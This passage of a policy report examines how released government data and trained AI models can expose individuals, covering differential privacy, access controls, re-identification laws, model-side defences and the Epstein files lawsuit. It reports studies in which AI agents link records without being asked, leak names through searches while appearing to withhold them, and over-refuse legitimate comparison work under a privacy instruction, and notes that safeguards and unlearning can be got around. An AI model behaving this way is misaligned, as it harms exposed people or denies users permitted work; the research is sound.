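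The proof also assumes that later processing never uses the confidential records again. A training corpus may contain a second release made from the same records, in which case the two epsilons add up. Dwork notes that this holds even if someone designs the second release after seeing the results of the first, and that the idea extends to separate analyses of overlapping datasets. If the second release is an exact count, it has no finite epsilon, so the combined release has no limit on privacy loss. An agency can therefore guarantee a limit on what its own protected figures add to an attacker's knowledge, but not on what the attacker will know in total.

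The limit also applies to one record at a time, and relatives often share private traits. Suppose a household has four people of the same ethnicity, each with a record. Changing all four records means applying the limit four times, so an epsilon of 0.5 for one person becomes 2 for the household. An attacker who starts at even odds could then become 88 percent certain of the family's ethnicity, compared with 62 percent for a person living alone.

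Finally, differential privacy does not protect people from true generalisations about a group. Bun and colleagues give the example of Mr. S, a smoker aged 40. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer before he was born, without any data from him. Anyone who knows that he smokes can therefore conclude that his risk is higher, and an insurer could charge him more even though the conclusion does not depend on his data. A model trained on protected statistics can make many such guesses about people's incomes or health, and some will be correct.

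### Keeping the file away from the public

An agency can also withhold the detailed file from the public and let approved researchers use it. In a research data centre, researchers work on confidential records in a secure setting, and staff check their results before they leave. A data-use agreement is looser. The researcher receives a copy of the file and signs a contract that typically forbids identifying anyone or passing the file on.

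An attacker's model can't memorize a file that never reaches its training corpus, and an agent can't link records it can't open. Even a light restriction, such as requiring registration, may help. GPT-4 could name the table of credit records but not reproduce it, and that table was available only to people who registered. This is only one file, though, and registration may not be the reason.

Restricted access has two weak points. First, every table that leaves the centre is a release, and enough tables can be solved like the brewery totals. Second, people with access can misuse it or make mistakes. A researcher who holds a copy under an agreement might paste it into an AI service to save time, and the agency would probably never know. A secure centre makes this much harder than a contract does, because the file stays inside.

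Restricting access means fewer people can use the data. *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system* (Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that federal agencies hold much socially valuable data that researchers can't use at all or can use only under onerous conditions. Reporters, students and small local governments are even less likely to get access. Restricting access also leaves fewer people able to notice errors. Researchers once found errors in the Census Bureau's public microdata that came from the Bureau's own processing, and the Bureau later released corrections.

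Managers of restricted data often use a checklist called the Five Safes, which covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. *Privacy Act Submission*, a response to a review of Australia's privacy law, advises the government not to recommend the checklist in its current form. It argues instead for technical measures that protect against "an identified threat model", an explicit description of the attacker. It also proposes treating de-identified data as personal information until someone proves the protection adequate. Few of the files described in earlier sections would have met this standard.

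### Making re-identification a crime

Another approach leaves the file public and forbids people to identify anyone in it. Section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it (the controller). Using illegally re-identified data without the controller's consent is also an offence.

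The Act includes several defences. People may re-identify data to prevent or detect crime, and by April 2026 an amended section 171 also covered investigating it. Journalists and academics have a defence if they reasonably believe that the re-identification is in the public interest and intend to publish. People who test whether de-identification works, without intending to cause damage or distress, also have a defence if they reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest and notify the regulator or the controller without undue delay, within 72 hours where feasible.

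Australia's government proposed a harsher law after Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague broke the encryption in the published medical bills. The Attorney-General announced it on 28 September 2016 and, according to the Parliament of Australia, introduced the bill on 12 October. Mondaq's *Re-identification of de-identified government data to be criminalised* (2016) reports that the bill covered attempted as well as successful re-identification, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. It would have applied from the date of the announcement, before Parliament had seen the text. iTnews' *Govt could lose its battle to criminalise data re-identification* (2017) adds that the bill would have made it a crime to say publicly that a dataset could be re-identified.

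The three researchers argued against the bill. According to Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2016), in *Comments on the proposed amendments to the Privacy Act to criminalise re-identification*, they would not have found the encryption flaw if the law had been in force that September, and the file would probably still have been online. The bill exempted research only if a minister approved it or the agency had hired the researcher. Culnane and colleagues also objected that a ban on re-identification is aimed at the wrong act. The cases they describe make the point well (the first is based on Sweeney's Massachusetts match, and the others are invented):

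| Case | Harmful? | Would the UK offence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a state premier's medical record and posts it to him with advice to improve privacy | No | Probably not, if she also tells the regulator or the publisher in time |
| A man asks his wife to check whether his record is findable, and she finds it | No | No, because he consented |
| A journalist narrows a man down to two records, both HIV positive, and could expose him | Yes, if published | Unclear, since neither record is tied to him |
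| A bank strips names from its own list, links it to a government file, and cuts off the credit of customers with a terminal illness | Yes | Unclear, since the bank never matches a name to a record |

The last column is an interpretation of the Act's wording, and no court appears to have settled how that wording applies to cases like these. The UK defences cover most harmless cases, which makes the Act a better law than the Australian bill. But someone could still use released data to do harm without clearly committing the offence.

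Labor and Greens senators called the bill disproportionate and complained that it neglected the consequences for agencies that release poorly de-identified data. It stalled over fears that it would send researchers to prison, then lapsed. *Govt has another go at criminalising data re-identification* (Sadler, 2021) reports that a government discussion paper proposed reviving it with amendments. By 2023, the government had committed to penalties for "malicious re-identification" intended to harm someone, according to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*. This narrower offence is closer to what Culnane and colleagues had asked for. The review behind it also proposed requiring organisations to take reasonable steps to protect de-identified data from re-identification (FPF, *What to Expect from the Review of Australia’s Privacy Act*).

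### Who would notice?

A ban deters people only if they expect to be caught, and re-identification leaves little trace. The attacker downloads a public file, as thousands of others do, and compares it with other data in private. The person in the record usually doesn't find out. An AI company might spot suspicious requests in its logs, but an attacker can avoid this by running an open-weight model privately, and some of these models were among the best in the AGENTDOXX tests. Most people who admit to re-identifying data are researchers, so a ban is most likely to be enforced against people who intend no harm.

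Enforcement in the UK is also limited. *Why is the ICO so quiet about prosecutions?* (2025), a post on the law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, notes the low number of prosecutions by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator. It reports finding nothing on the ICO's website for people who want to report an offence, except a brief reference on page 61 of a long guide. The post gives no count of prosecutions under section 171.

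AI agents also make intent a problem, because they sometimes link records without being asked, as in the InferLink tests. An official whose agent does this has not knowingly re-identified anyone. A court might call the official reckless for knowing that agents do this and using one on the files anyway, but most users probably don't know.

Violations of contract terms are also hard to detect, and the terms bind fewer people. An agency can make everyone who downloads a file agree not to identify anyone in it, and can sue anyone who breaks the agreement or cut off their access. But it has no contract with someone who gets the file from a friend, or with a company whose crawler finds a copy on another site. The terms are still useful for honest users because they make clear what is forbidden and give employers a reason to set their own rules.

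### What a takedown leaves behind

Once an agency has published a file, its main remedy is to take it down, which stops new downloads from the official site but does not remove existing copies. An archiving project, for example, had already copied the Epstein files when the Justice Department took them down. *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, a law review article on data brokers, calls online data "notoriously impossible to erase completely". Dwork and the co-signatories also mention a government working paper on protecting economic statistics that still appeared in Google's results on 22 June 2026, after the Commerce Department had purged it.

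Those files were online for up to about two weeks, which is long enough for many copies to be made. Suppose a crawler visits a site on one random day in each 30-day period. It has about a 47 percent chance of finding a file that stays up for 14 days. With five independent crawlers, the chance that at least one finds the file is about 96 percent. Not every crawled file ends up in a training corpus, but the agency can't tell which ones do.

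Taking down a file does not change a model that has already trained on it. The company that built the model can replace the version on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. The agency may not know which companies to contact.

The fact that a release can't be undone matters most for rules that depend on what attackers know. A coarsened table may be safe when it is released, but ten years later a firm may publish its staff numbers, or another agency may release a matching file, that lets someone work out the values the table was meant to hide. The agency can't fix this by rounding the old table more heavily, because copies of the released version are already public. Differential privacy avoids this problem because later information can't weaken its limit on privacy loss, and no later government can remove the noise from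 copies already in circulation. A government could still publish the original records, which the agency keeps.

### Guarantees, better odds and blame

The table sorts the rules by what each one offers against an attacker with a capable model and every other public file.

| Rule | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with a small epsilon | A guarantee that one person's record adds little to what anyone can learn | Other releases, facts shared by a household, generalisations about groups |
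| Differential privacy with a large epsilon | A guarantee too weak to mean much, though the noise may still defeat known attacks | Attacks nobody has tried |
| Coarsening and suppression | Better odds, and near-certainty for a few totals that each cover many people | Combinations of detailed totals with each other or with outside figures |
| Research data centres | Much better odds, because outsiders never get the file | Published results, dishonest or careless insiders |
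| Data-use agreements | Somewhat better odds, and someone to blame | Copies beyond the signatory's control |
| Criminal bans and terms on public files | Mostly blame, with some deterrence for people who fear being caught | Undetected attackers, harm that involves no re-identification |
| Takedown | Fewer new copies | Existing copies and trained models |

The June 2026 order bars the Census Bureau from using the rule in the top row for new statistical products. For detailed local tables, the Bureau now has to meet its absolute duty of confidentiality under Title 13 with methods that only reduce the risk of disclosure.

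## What can defences in and around the model guarantee?

An agency has little control over a file once it is public. The companies that build AI models can still limit the harm when they prepare the training corpus, during training, after training, and when the model answers a user. Of their measures, only training with differential privacy has a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee covers a stretch of text rather than a person.

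### Removing duplicates

Developers usually begin by deleting repeated text, since models mostly memorize what they see many times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 50 email addresses and phone numbers, and they varied the number of copies of each between training runs. They then gave the model the text that came before each detail. With one copy, the model reproduced none of the details. With five copies it reproduced 36 percent, with ten 90 percent, and with fifty 98 percent. In this test, deleting the extra copies would have prevented the leaks.

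However, no number of copies is safe for every model. In a larger comparison by Noor and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64.4 percent of the details that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size, reproduced almost none at ten copies but 61.7 percent at fifty.

A model learns most of its text in the main training run, before the short final stage of fine-tuning. The best controlled evidence on the main run comes from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, some on an ordinary web corpus and some on the same corpus with planted texts. The planted texts included invented biographies and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which contain details of people's lives. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, so they knew exactly how often each model had seen it.

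Sixteen copies were enough for the 8-billion-weight model to fill in missing personal details with close to 100 percent accuracy when the tester supplied nearly everything else in the document. Accuracy was much lower when the tester supplied only a name. The same number of copies left a weaker trace when the corpus held 500 billion tokens than when it held 100 billion.

Timing also had a large effect. The finished model had not memorized planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, because later training overwrote what it had learned. Models memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

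Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus and place it early in training. Both recommendations are hard to follow for personal information. A developer that could identify sensitive passages well enough to move them could delete them instead. Crawling more of the web to enlarge the corpus may also bring in more copies of the same page. The 8-billion-weight model memorized texts at lower repetition than the smaller one did, so using larger models counteracts the dilution from a larger corpus. The timing result also points to a risk for organizations that fine-tune a model on their own case files, because those files come last in training, when a model is most likely to retain them.

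Deleting duplicates also misses text that says the same thing in other words. Wei and colleagues trained models on the planted biographies, wording every copy differently, and the models still reproduced the details. At high repetition, the larger model trained on these reworded copies was better at producing the details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Software that looks for matching passages therefore does little to protect a person whose arrest appears in thirty differently worded news reports.

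Developers also put some repetition back into the training data. The training mixture for Google's Gemma 2 models draws more heavily on some sources than others and can include a single document up to seven times.

### Filtering out personal details

If a filter deletes or masks a Social Security number in a corpus, no model trained on that corpus can leak it, however many times it appeared. But filters miss details that fit no pattern, as in the CommonPool audit.

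In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much can still be inferred from text after personal information is removed. They ran patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams through several removal methods, including a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure. They then simulated an attacker who knew three paraphrased facts about a patient and used them to find the most similar record in the cleaned set. Finally, they used a language model to estimate what share of the facts in the original description could be inferred from that record. For the Azure tool, the share was 74 percent.

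The 74 percent figure measures how much someone learns after finding the right record, not the share of names the tool missed. Most of a patient description consists of symptoms, habits and history, which the tool is not built to remove and which make the text useful. The test also shows that removing names did little to stop an attacker finding the record. It is a demanding test, because the three facts the attacker started with came from that same record.

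Xin and colleagues replaced the notes with artificial ones generated by a small language model trained on the originals. An attacker could still infer 48 percent of the information. Training that model with differential privacy protected the patients best, but a second model answered the exam questions worse with the resulting notes than with no notes.

### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also limit how much any one passage affects the model. Training normally works through the corpus in batches, and for each batch the software calculates how every example would change the weights. In differentially private training, the software shrinks any example's change that exceeds a fixed size, adds up the changes, and mixes in enough random noise to hide whether a particular example was there. The same definition applies as for census tables, with the trained model as the published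 result and epsilon as the limit on how much one example can affect it.

Google has trained the largest openly released model that uses this method from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. Its epsilon is at most 2, a far stronger limit than the 2020 census's 19.61. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training corpus and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. They detected no memorization, though every earlier Gemma model had memorized some text.

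VaultGemma appears to have no larger successor. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it to show that the method works at production scale, and focused on protecting the smaller datasets that companies use for fine-tuning. VaultGemma is tiny compared with the models in the extraction experiments, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 670 times as many weights.

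The noise makes the model less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Choosing how a short passage continues (HellaSwag) | Easy school science (ARC-E) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.1 | 51.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 47.9 | 51.1 | 6.0 |

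Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, estimate that the privacy method sets the model back by about five years of progress. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, as one would expect, because a method that stops a model from retaining a stranger's address also makes it hard to retain an obscure date.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with differential privacy also state more falsehoods. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J-6B to write encyclopedia articles, including some on AI products that did not exist when its original training data ended, and checked each claim against the real article. For those products, the real articles supported 37.7 percent of the model's claims without differential privacy, 33.8 percent with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6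 percent with a stricter epsilon of 8. The last figure was slightly below the 32.9 percent the model scored before fine-tuning. The drops are modest, and the one at 16 was not statistically significant, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

Noise spreads the model's predictions more evenly over possible next words, so wrong ones come out more often. When the models had failed to learn something, they made something up instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues used articles about AI and science, not people, in their tests, but a model that behaves this way could also harm someone it has barely learned about by giving the wrong employer or criminal record for them.

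### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. Google's software cuts long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact about someone occurs in just one sequence, the model's answers would be much the same had it never trained on that sequence. But the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

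Epsilons add up across sequences about one person, as they do across the members of a household. If each sequence is protected at an epsilon of 2 and five sequences contain information about the same woman, she is protected only at an epsilon of 10. The model can then be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce a given output with her text in the corpus as without it. An attacker who started at even odds that her text was in the corpus could become 99.995 percent certain, compared with 88 percent for a single sequence.

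A single interview transcript of 3,800 words fills five sequences. If the training recipe sampled that document seven times, it would fill 35, because Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues count repeated copies as separate units. The epsilon would then be 70, which guarantees no meaningful protection.

These are limits on the worst case, and actual leakage is probably much lower. In the fine-tuning experiments by Noor and colleagues, four models trained with an epsilon of 5 reproduced none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts. In 960 of those attempts, the detail had appeared 50 times in the training data, which raises the formal limit to an epsilon of 250 and guarantees nothing. The noise therefore stopped an attack that the theorem does not rule out. Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed, and their models were small.

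Differential privacy substantially reduced accuracy there too. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33 percent. Training with differential privacy lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 86.5 to 73.8 percent, Llama 3.2 1B's from 78.8 to 47.4 percent, and VaultGemma's from 54.1 to 32.4 percent, which is no better than guessing.

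Another version keeps the cap on each example's influence but leaves out the noise. It reduced accuracy very little and delayed the leaks in two of the four models. In Gemma 3 1B, however, it raised the share of leaked details at 50 copies from 61.7 to 83.3 percent.

A developer could make the person the unit of protection by limiting the combined influence of everything written about them. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better where the data map clearly to users, as messages in an app do. Web text has no such mapping. A page may mention forty people, and the same person may appear under a maiden name, a nickname or a case number. The developer would first have to work out which passages are about whom, which itself requires linking records on a huge scale.

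### Unlearning

The remaining defences apply to a model that already exists. The surest way to remove text from such a model is to retrain it from scratch without that text, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

Wei and colleagues could test unlearning properly because they knew which texts they had planted and had a matching model that had never seen them. They used three unlearning methods to try to remove half of the texts they had planted 256 times while keeping the other half. All three weakened the model's memory of the half they were meant to remove, but also made it worse on the half they were meant to keep and on other texts of the same kind. SatImp came closest to the goal but did not reach it. If the biographies had been real, removing one person's data on request would have made the model less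 accurate about other people.

The methods also need a list of what to remove, which nobody can read directly from a model's weights. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tried to draw one up for 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a large web presence and half a small one. Staufer wrote facts about each person, such as occupation, birthplace and languages spoken, as sentences, each in eleven wordings. The test compared the probability a model gave a sentence when it contained the true answer and when it contained each of 100 wrong ones. To filter out guesses, it subtracted what the model would predict for a person in general and for people with similar names.

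The result depends heavily on what counts as memorizing a fact. Under a strict standard, where the true answer must come first for every wording of the question, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8 percent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 percent of those about the lesser-known. If any one wording is enough, the rate for the well-known group exceeds 80 percent. The looser standard is the relevant one for someone who wants their details removed, because an attacker needs only one question that works. A developer who tested a single wording would miss many of the memorized facts.

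A deeper limit of Staufer's method is that the tester must already know the true answer. The method therefore works for a birthplace in Wikidata but not for a diagnosis from a leaked case file that the person concerned has never seen. Even a complete copy of the source page would not show which facts the model retained, since Wei and colleagues found that a model may retain one fact from a document and lose another.

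Companies can also plant their own secrets in the training data and check whether they come out. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) show in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that such an audit can easily mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to rewrite clumsy emails, and attached four-digit codes to some of the emails. Codes that appeared twice left a clear trace when the data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but left no trace when every code appeared just twice.

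Whether the code appeared in the email the model was trained to rewrite made an even bigger difference. If it did, the model learned to copy the code and hardly memorized it, even after many repetitions. If the code appeared only in the answer, a few repetitions were enough for the model to memorize it. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result under one design is not enough evidence of low risk under another. An auditor who plants codes in the input emails could therefore pass a model that leaks.

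Unlearned material can also be recovered. Staufer cites several groups that did this by training the model a little further or by getting around its safeguards. Unlearning may be a reasonable response to a complaint, but a company can't honestly tell the person that the information is gone.

### Blocking outputs

A company can check each reply before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. Some filters compare the reply with a list of forbidden content, and others use a second model to judge it. The software then blocks or rewrites any reply that fails the check. A filter can start working on the day a complaint arrives, sooner than any change to the training could take effect.

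A filter can block only what it is set up to detect. A list of private addresses to block is itself a sensitive file, and it contains only the details somebody has reported. A rule that blocks anything resembling a phone number would also block a hospital's number. Because models sometimes reproduce a passage in different words, a filter that looks for exact copies will miss some of what they have memorized.

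None of the experiments described here measured how many personal details an output filter stops. People have extracted whole books from chatbots, which suggests that safeguards are much less effective against people trying to defeat them than in ordinary use.

### Masking documents and instructing agents

Everything so far concerns what a model memorizes. But an agent may not need memorized data to identify the person in a transcript without names, because it can read the transcript and search the web. Defences against this kind of identification apply to either the document or the agent.

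Wen and Li tested both kinds on 143 of their imaginary interviews. They used only interviews that at least one of twelve model configurations had already solved, so the percentages below are far higher than they would be for interviews in general.

| Defence | Correctly identified, average of 12 configurations | Most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organizations | 62.0% | 85.3% |
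| The same, then a paraphrase of the whole text | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks passages to delete | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| An instruction tells the agent not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

After the masking, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the interviews, and Kimi K3 reached that figure by itself. The software had changed only 0.42 percent of the characters. The identifying details are usually in ordinary phrasing, such as a job described together with a project and the years it ran, which a tool that searches for names misses.

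Deleting passages that had helped earlier attackers worked much better, and it removed 2.64 percent of the characters. This is probably the most promising result for an agency that redacts documents, because the tool learns from attacks that a human reviewer would have to imagine. But it learned from these particular models and this kind of interview, and nobody has tried it on case files.

Replacing true details with false ones prevented every model from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Like adding noise to a table, this makes the published document inaccurate. A court or an investigating agency could hardly change a witness's employer in an official transcript. Some models also attributed the resulting inconsistencies to transcription errors and still named the right person.

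The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect on average, but also the least consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 96.5 percent to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with the instruction than without it. Wen and Li found that of the 989 answers that withheld a name, 37 percent came after a search had already returned it, and 58 percent still gave revealing details such as the person's job, employer and field of research. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet its searches had found the right person for 62 percent of the interviews. When a search finds the name, it is in the agent's logs even if the user doesn't see it, and a detailed enough description will let the user find it with one search.

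Privacy instructions can also get in the way of legitimate work. Ko and colleagues added one to their InferLink tests, in which an agent compares a table of named people with a nameless one. On ordinary analysis questions, the instruction cut the share of cases in which Claude 4.5 linked the person who appeared in both tables from 77 to 7 percent, and the model's task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user had a reason to look for one person, such as checking whether a particular customer was posting anonymous reviews, linking fell from 98 to 3 percent, but the task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because the model refused much of the legitimate comparison. GPT-5 cut its linking almost as far, from 85 to 2 percent, and its score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The effect on legitimate work therefore depends on how well a model can separate the permitted part of a job from the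 rest.

### What happens when someone else runs the model

When a developer releases a model's weights, only some of these protections go with them. Protections applied to the corpus or during training are built into every copy. So is unlearning, though someone with the weights can train the model further and may bring the removed material back. Output filters and instructions usually run on the company's own servers and do not come with the download. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, identified 7.0 percent of Wen and Li's sample with the privacy instruction and 97.2 percent without it, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the instruction out.

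Even differential privacy protects only the data it was applied to. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without it, the model reproduced 45.8 percent of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data, despite the guarantee on its original corpus. If a hospital chose VaultGemma for its privacy and then trained it on patient letters without further protection, the guarantee would not cover those patients.

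A careful developer also cannot prevent leaks from other developers' models. Suppose ten companies train on the same page, and each of their models has a 2 percent chance of revealing an address on it. If the chances are independent, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one model will reveal it. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because a widely copied address tends to leak from several models or from none. If one company removed the page from its corpus and reduced its own chance to zero, the 18 percent would fall to about 17 percent.

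## Who answers when someone is exposed?

When someone's details leak, as many as five parties may share the blame: the agency that released the record, whoever copied it into a training corpus, the developer that trained a model on it, the company that offers the model to the public, and the person who used it to find someone. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, crawls the web, trains models and runs the search engine that uses them. The table outlines the relevant US law.

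| Party | Main duty | Who can enforce it | What an exposed person can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Not to disclose personal records without consent or a legal exception | The person, in federal court | Proven financial losses, with a minimum of $1,000 | Careless mistakes |
| Corpus compiler | State privacy rules, if it is a large enough business | State officials | Usually nothing directly | Non-profits, and information from government records |
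| Model developer | No unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal and state officials | Usually nothing directly | No clear duty to keep personal facts out of a model |
| Deploying company | Not to publicise private facts | The person, in state or federal court | Damages, possibly an order to remove the details | Legal immunity and free speech |
| Re-identifier | Not to publicise private facts or break the terms of a dataset | The person or the agency | Damages | Finding the culprit |

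### The Epstein files lawsuit

The main current test of these rules is a lawsuit over the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. A law of 19 November 2025 ordered the department to publish the files but let it withhold details that identified victims. The department put about 3.5 million pages online between 19 December and 30 January. Salon's *DOJ release exposes dozens of Epstein victims' names and nude photos* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 names that officials failed to redact, some of which appeared more than 100 times.

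Lawyers for Epstein's victims asked a New York judge to step in. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files* (2026), one woman reported death threats after 51 entries included her banking details. The Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and blamed "technical or human error". Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials". Taken literally, that is about 35 of the 3.5 million pages, which is hard to reconcile with the number of documents withdrawn. The judge, who had overseen the criminal case against Epstein, called a hearing but warned, "I am not certain how helpful I can be."

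On 26 March 2026 a survivor sued the United States and Google in federal court in California on behalf of about 100 others. The complaint, Erickson Kramer Osborne's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (2026), alleges that strangers have called, emailed and threatened survivors. It also alleges that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, confirmed that the plaintiff's name was in the files and displayed her email address and a link for writing to her. Her lawyers say they notified Google several times in February and March.

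These details almost certainly came from live search, and the complaint does not allege that a model had memorized anything. AI Mode splits a question into smaller ones, runs many searches and writes an answer from the results. The answer quoted in the complaint referred to the early-2026 release and to searchable copies of it, and Google produced it within weeks of that release. Google could therefore probably stop such answers by removing the relevant pages from its search index, but that would not remove an address memorized in a model's weights.

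On 8 June four more survivors joined, and the plaintiffs added xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America*, describes the claims against xAI and Google in the same terms. Both companies allegedly kept showing survivors' details in search results and AI tools after the department had removed them and survivors had asked for their removal. The summary gives no example of an answer from xAI, so it is less clear where those details came from.

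In August all three defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 28 September Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let Google and xAI postpone discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, because she could decide their motion from the written claims alone. She refused the government the same delay because its motion raised more questions of fact and only the government held some of the evidence. The plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint on 13 November, which made the companies' motion moot, though they may file another. The judge had scheduled argument on the government's motion for 17 November.

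As of mid-November 2026, the court had not found that anyone broke the law, and the docket showed no ruling on whether any claims could go ahead. The court will not consider until September 2027 whether one lawsuit can represent all the survivors.

### The agency that released the data

The claim against the government rests on the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's records without written consent unless an exception applies. It covers records that an agency looks up by name or another identifier. Someone harmed by a disclosure can sue, but can recover money only if the agency's violation was "intentional or willful". Courts have read this as something worse than gross negligence, such as flagrant disregard for people's rights under the Act, so an agency that was merely careless does not owe damages.

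The survivors mainly argue that the department chose speed while knowing its review would miss names. They quote Blanche's 30 January letter to Congress, in which he called the search for documents "substantially manual and iterative" and acknowledged the limits of the department's software. They allege that some black boxes covered text without deleting it, and that whole batches of foreign-language files went unchecked for victims' details. FindLaw, a legal information site, also describes the flawed black boxes and adds that officials sometimes removed a name from an email's address line but left it in the message.

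Bloomberg Law's *Epstein Judge Moves to Shield Victim Privacy After Names Exposed* (2025) reports that in late November 2025, after documents released by Congress had exposed some women's names, the New York judge ordered the department to take new precautions. Although the order concerned grand jury material, it shows that officials also knew about this kind of mistake weeks before they published anything themselves.

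The survivors also allege a retaliatory motive, because some of the exposed women had campaigned for the release. The complaint offers little evidence for this beyond the women's own suspicions and the department's failure to press websites to remove copies.

Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that the defendants deny that the disclosure was wilful. The government's case has some force because Congress gave the department only 30 days to publish a huge archive, and the department took documents down when victims flagged them, aiming to repost redacted versions within 24 to 36 hours. A court could see this as a poor effort to comply, which the Act does not punish.

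Even a survivor who proves wilfulness may recover little. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that only people with some actual damages qualify for it. In 2012 the Court ruled that actual damages means financial loss, so a pilot whose HIV status one federal agency had passed to another could not recover for emotional distress. Most of the harm the survivors describe is fear, humiliation and renewed trauma, but they also list financial losses that could qualify, such as lost income and the cost of new phone numbers and counselling.

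If all 100 or so survivors proved some financial loss, the minimum awards would total about $100,000. A second check of 3.5 million pages would cost about $5.8 million, assuming two minutes a page at $50 an hour. Awards near the minimum would therefore give an agency little financial reason to check again, although larger proven losses and legal fees would increase what it owed.

The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents, with narrow exceptions, so a survivor from abroad may have no claim. Courts have generally concluded that it does not let them order an agency to take down improperly disclosed records. The Act is easiest to apply to records that contain a name or another identifier. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some of the released files gave only partial details, which persistent readers combined to identify people. A survivor identified that way would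 have to argue that the pieces together amounted to disclosing her record.

Some of the people exposed were not victims. DW found two versions of a recorded call to a tip line among the files, and one included the caller's full name and contact details. The 2025 law specifically protects victims, so the caller would have to rely on more general privacy rules. Defendants in an unrelated trial also found their names in the files and asked for a mistrial. The prosecutor could not explain how their documents had got there, and the judge tentatively refused the request.

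Under Title 13, a census employee who wilfully discloses protected information can face criminal penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act sets the same maximum penalties for staff and agents of federal agencies who wilfully disclose data collected under a promise of statistical confidentiality. These agents can include outside researchers who sign an agreement to work with such data.

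These laws are aimed at an employee who leaks a file. If the Census Bureau approves a table in good faith and someone later reconstructs a neighbour's record from it, no employee has wilfully disclosed anything. The laws don't cover the person who reconstructed the record, who never swore an oath. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges, so the neighbour cannot use these laws to sue. The Privacy Act also makes it a crime for officials to wilfully make a disclosure they know the Act forbids, with a fine of up to $5,000. Federal prosecutors would have to bring those charges too, so any prosecution over the Epstein files would fall to the Justice Department, which released them.

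Oversight bodies can act without a lawsuit. DOJ OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, told senators in an April letter that it had opened an audit of compliance with the 2025 law. Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the Republican-led committee also faulted the release in November. These inquiries can show what went wrong, but they do not compensate anyone. A bill introduced in July would let survivors and state governments sue the department for breaking the 2025 law, so they would not have to fit their claims into the Privacy Act.

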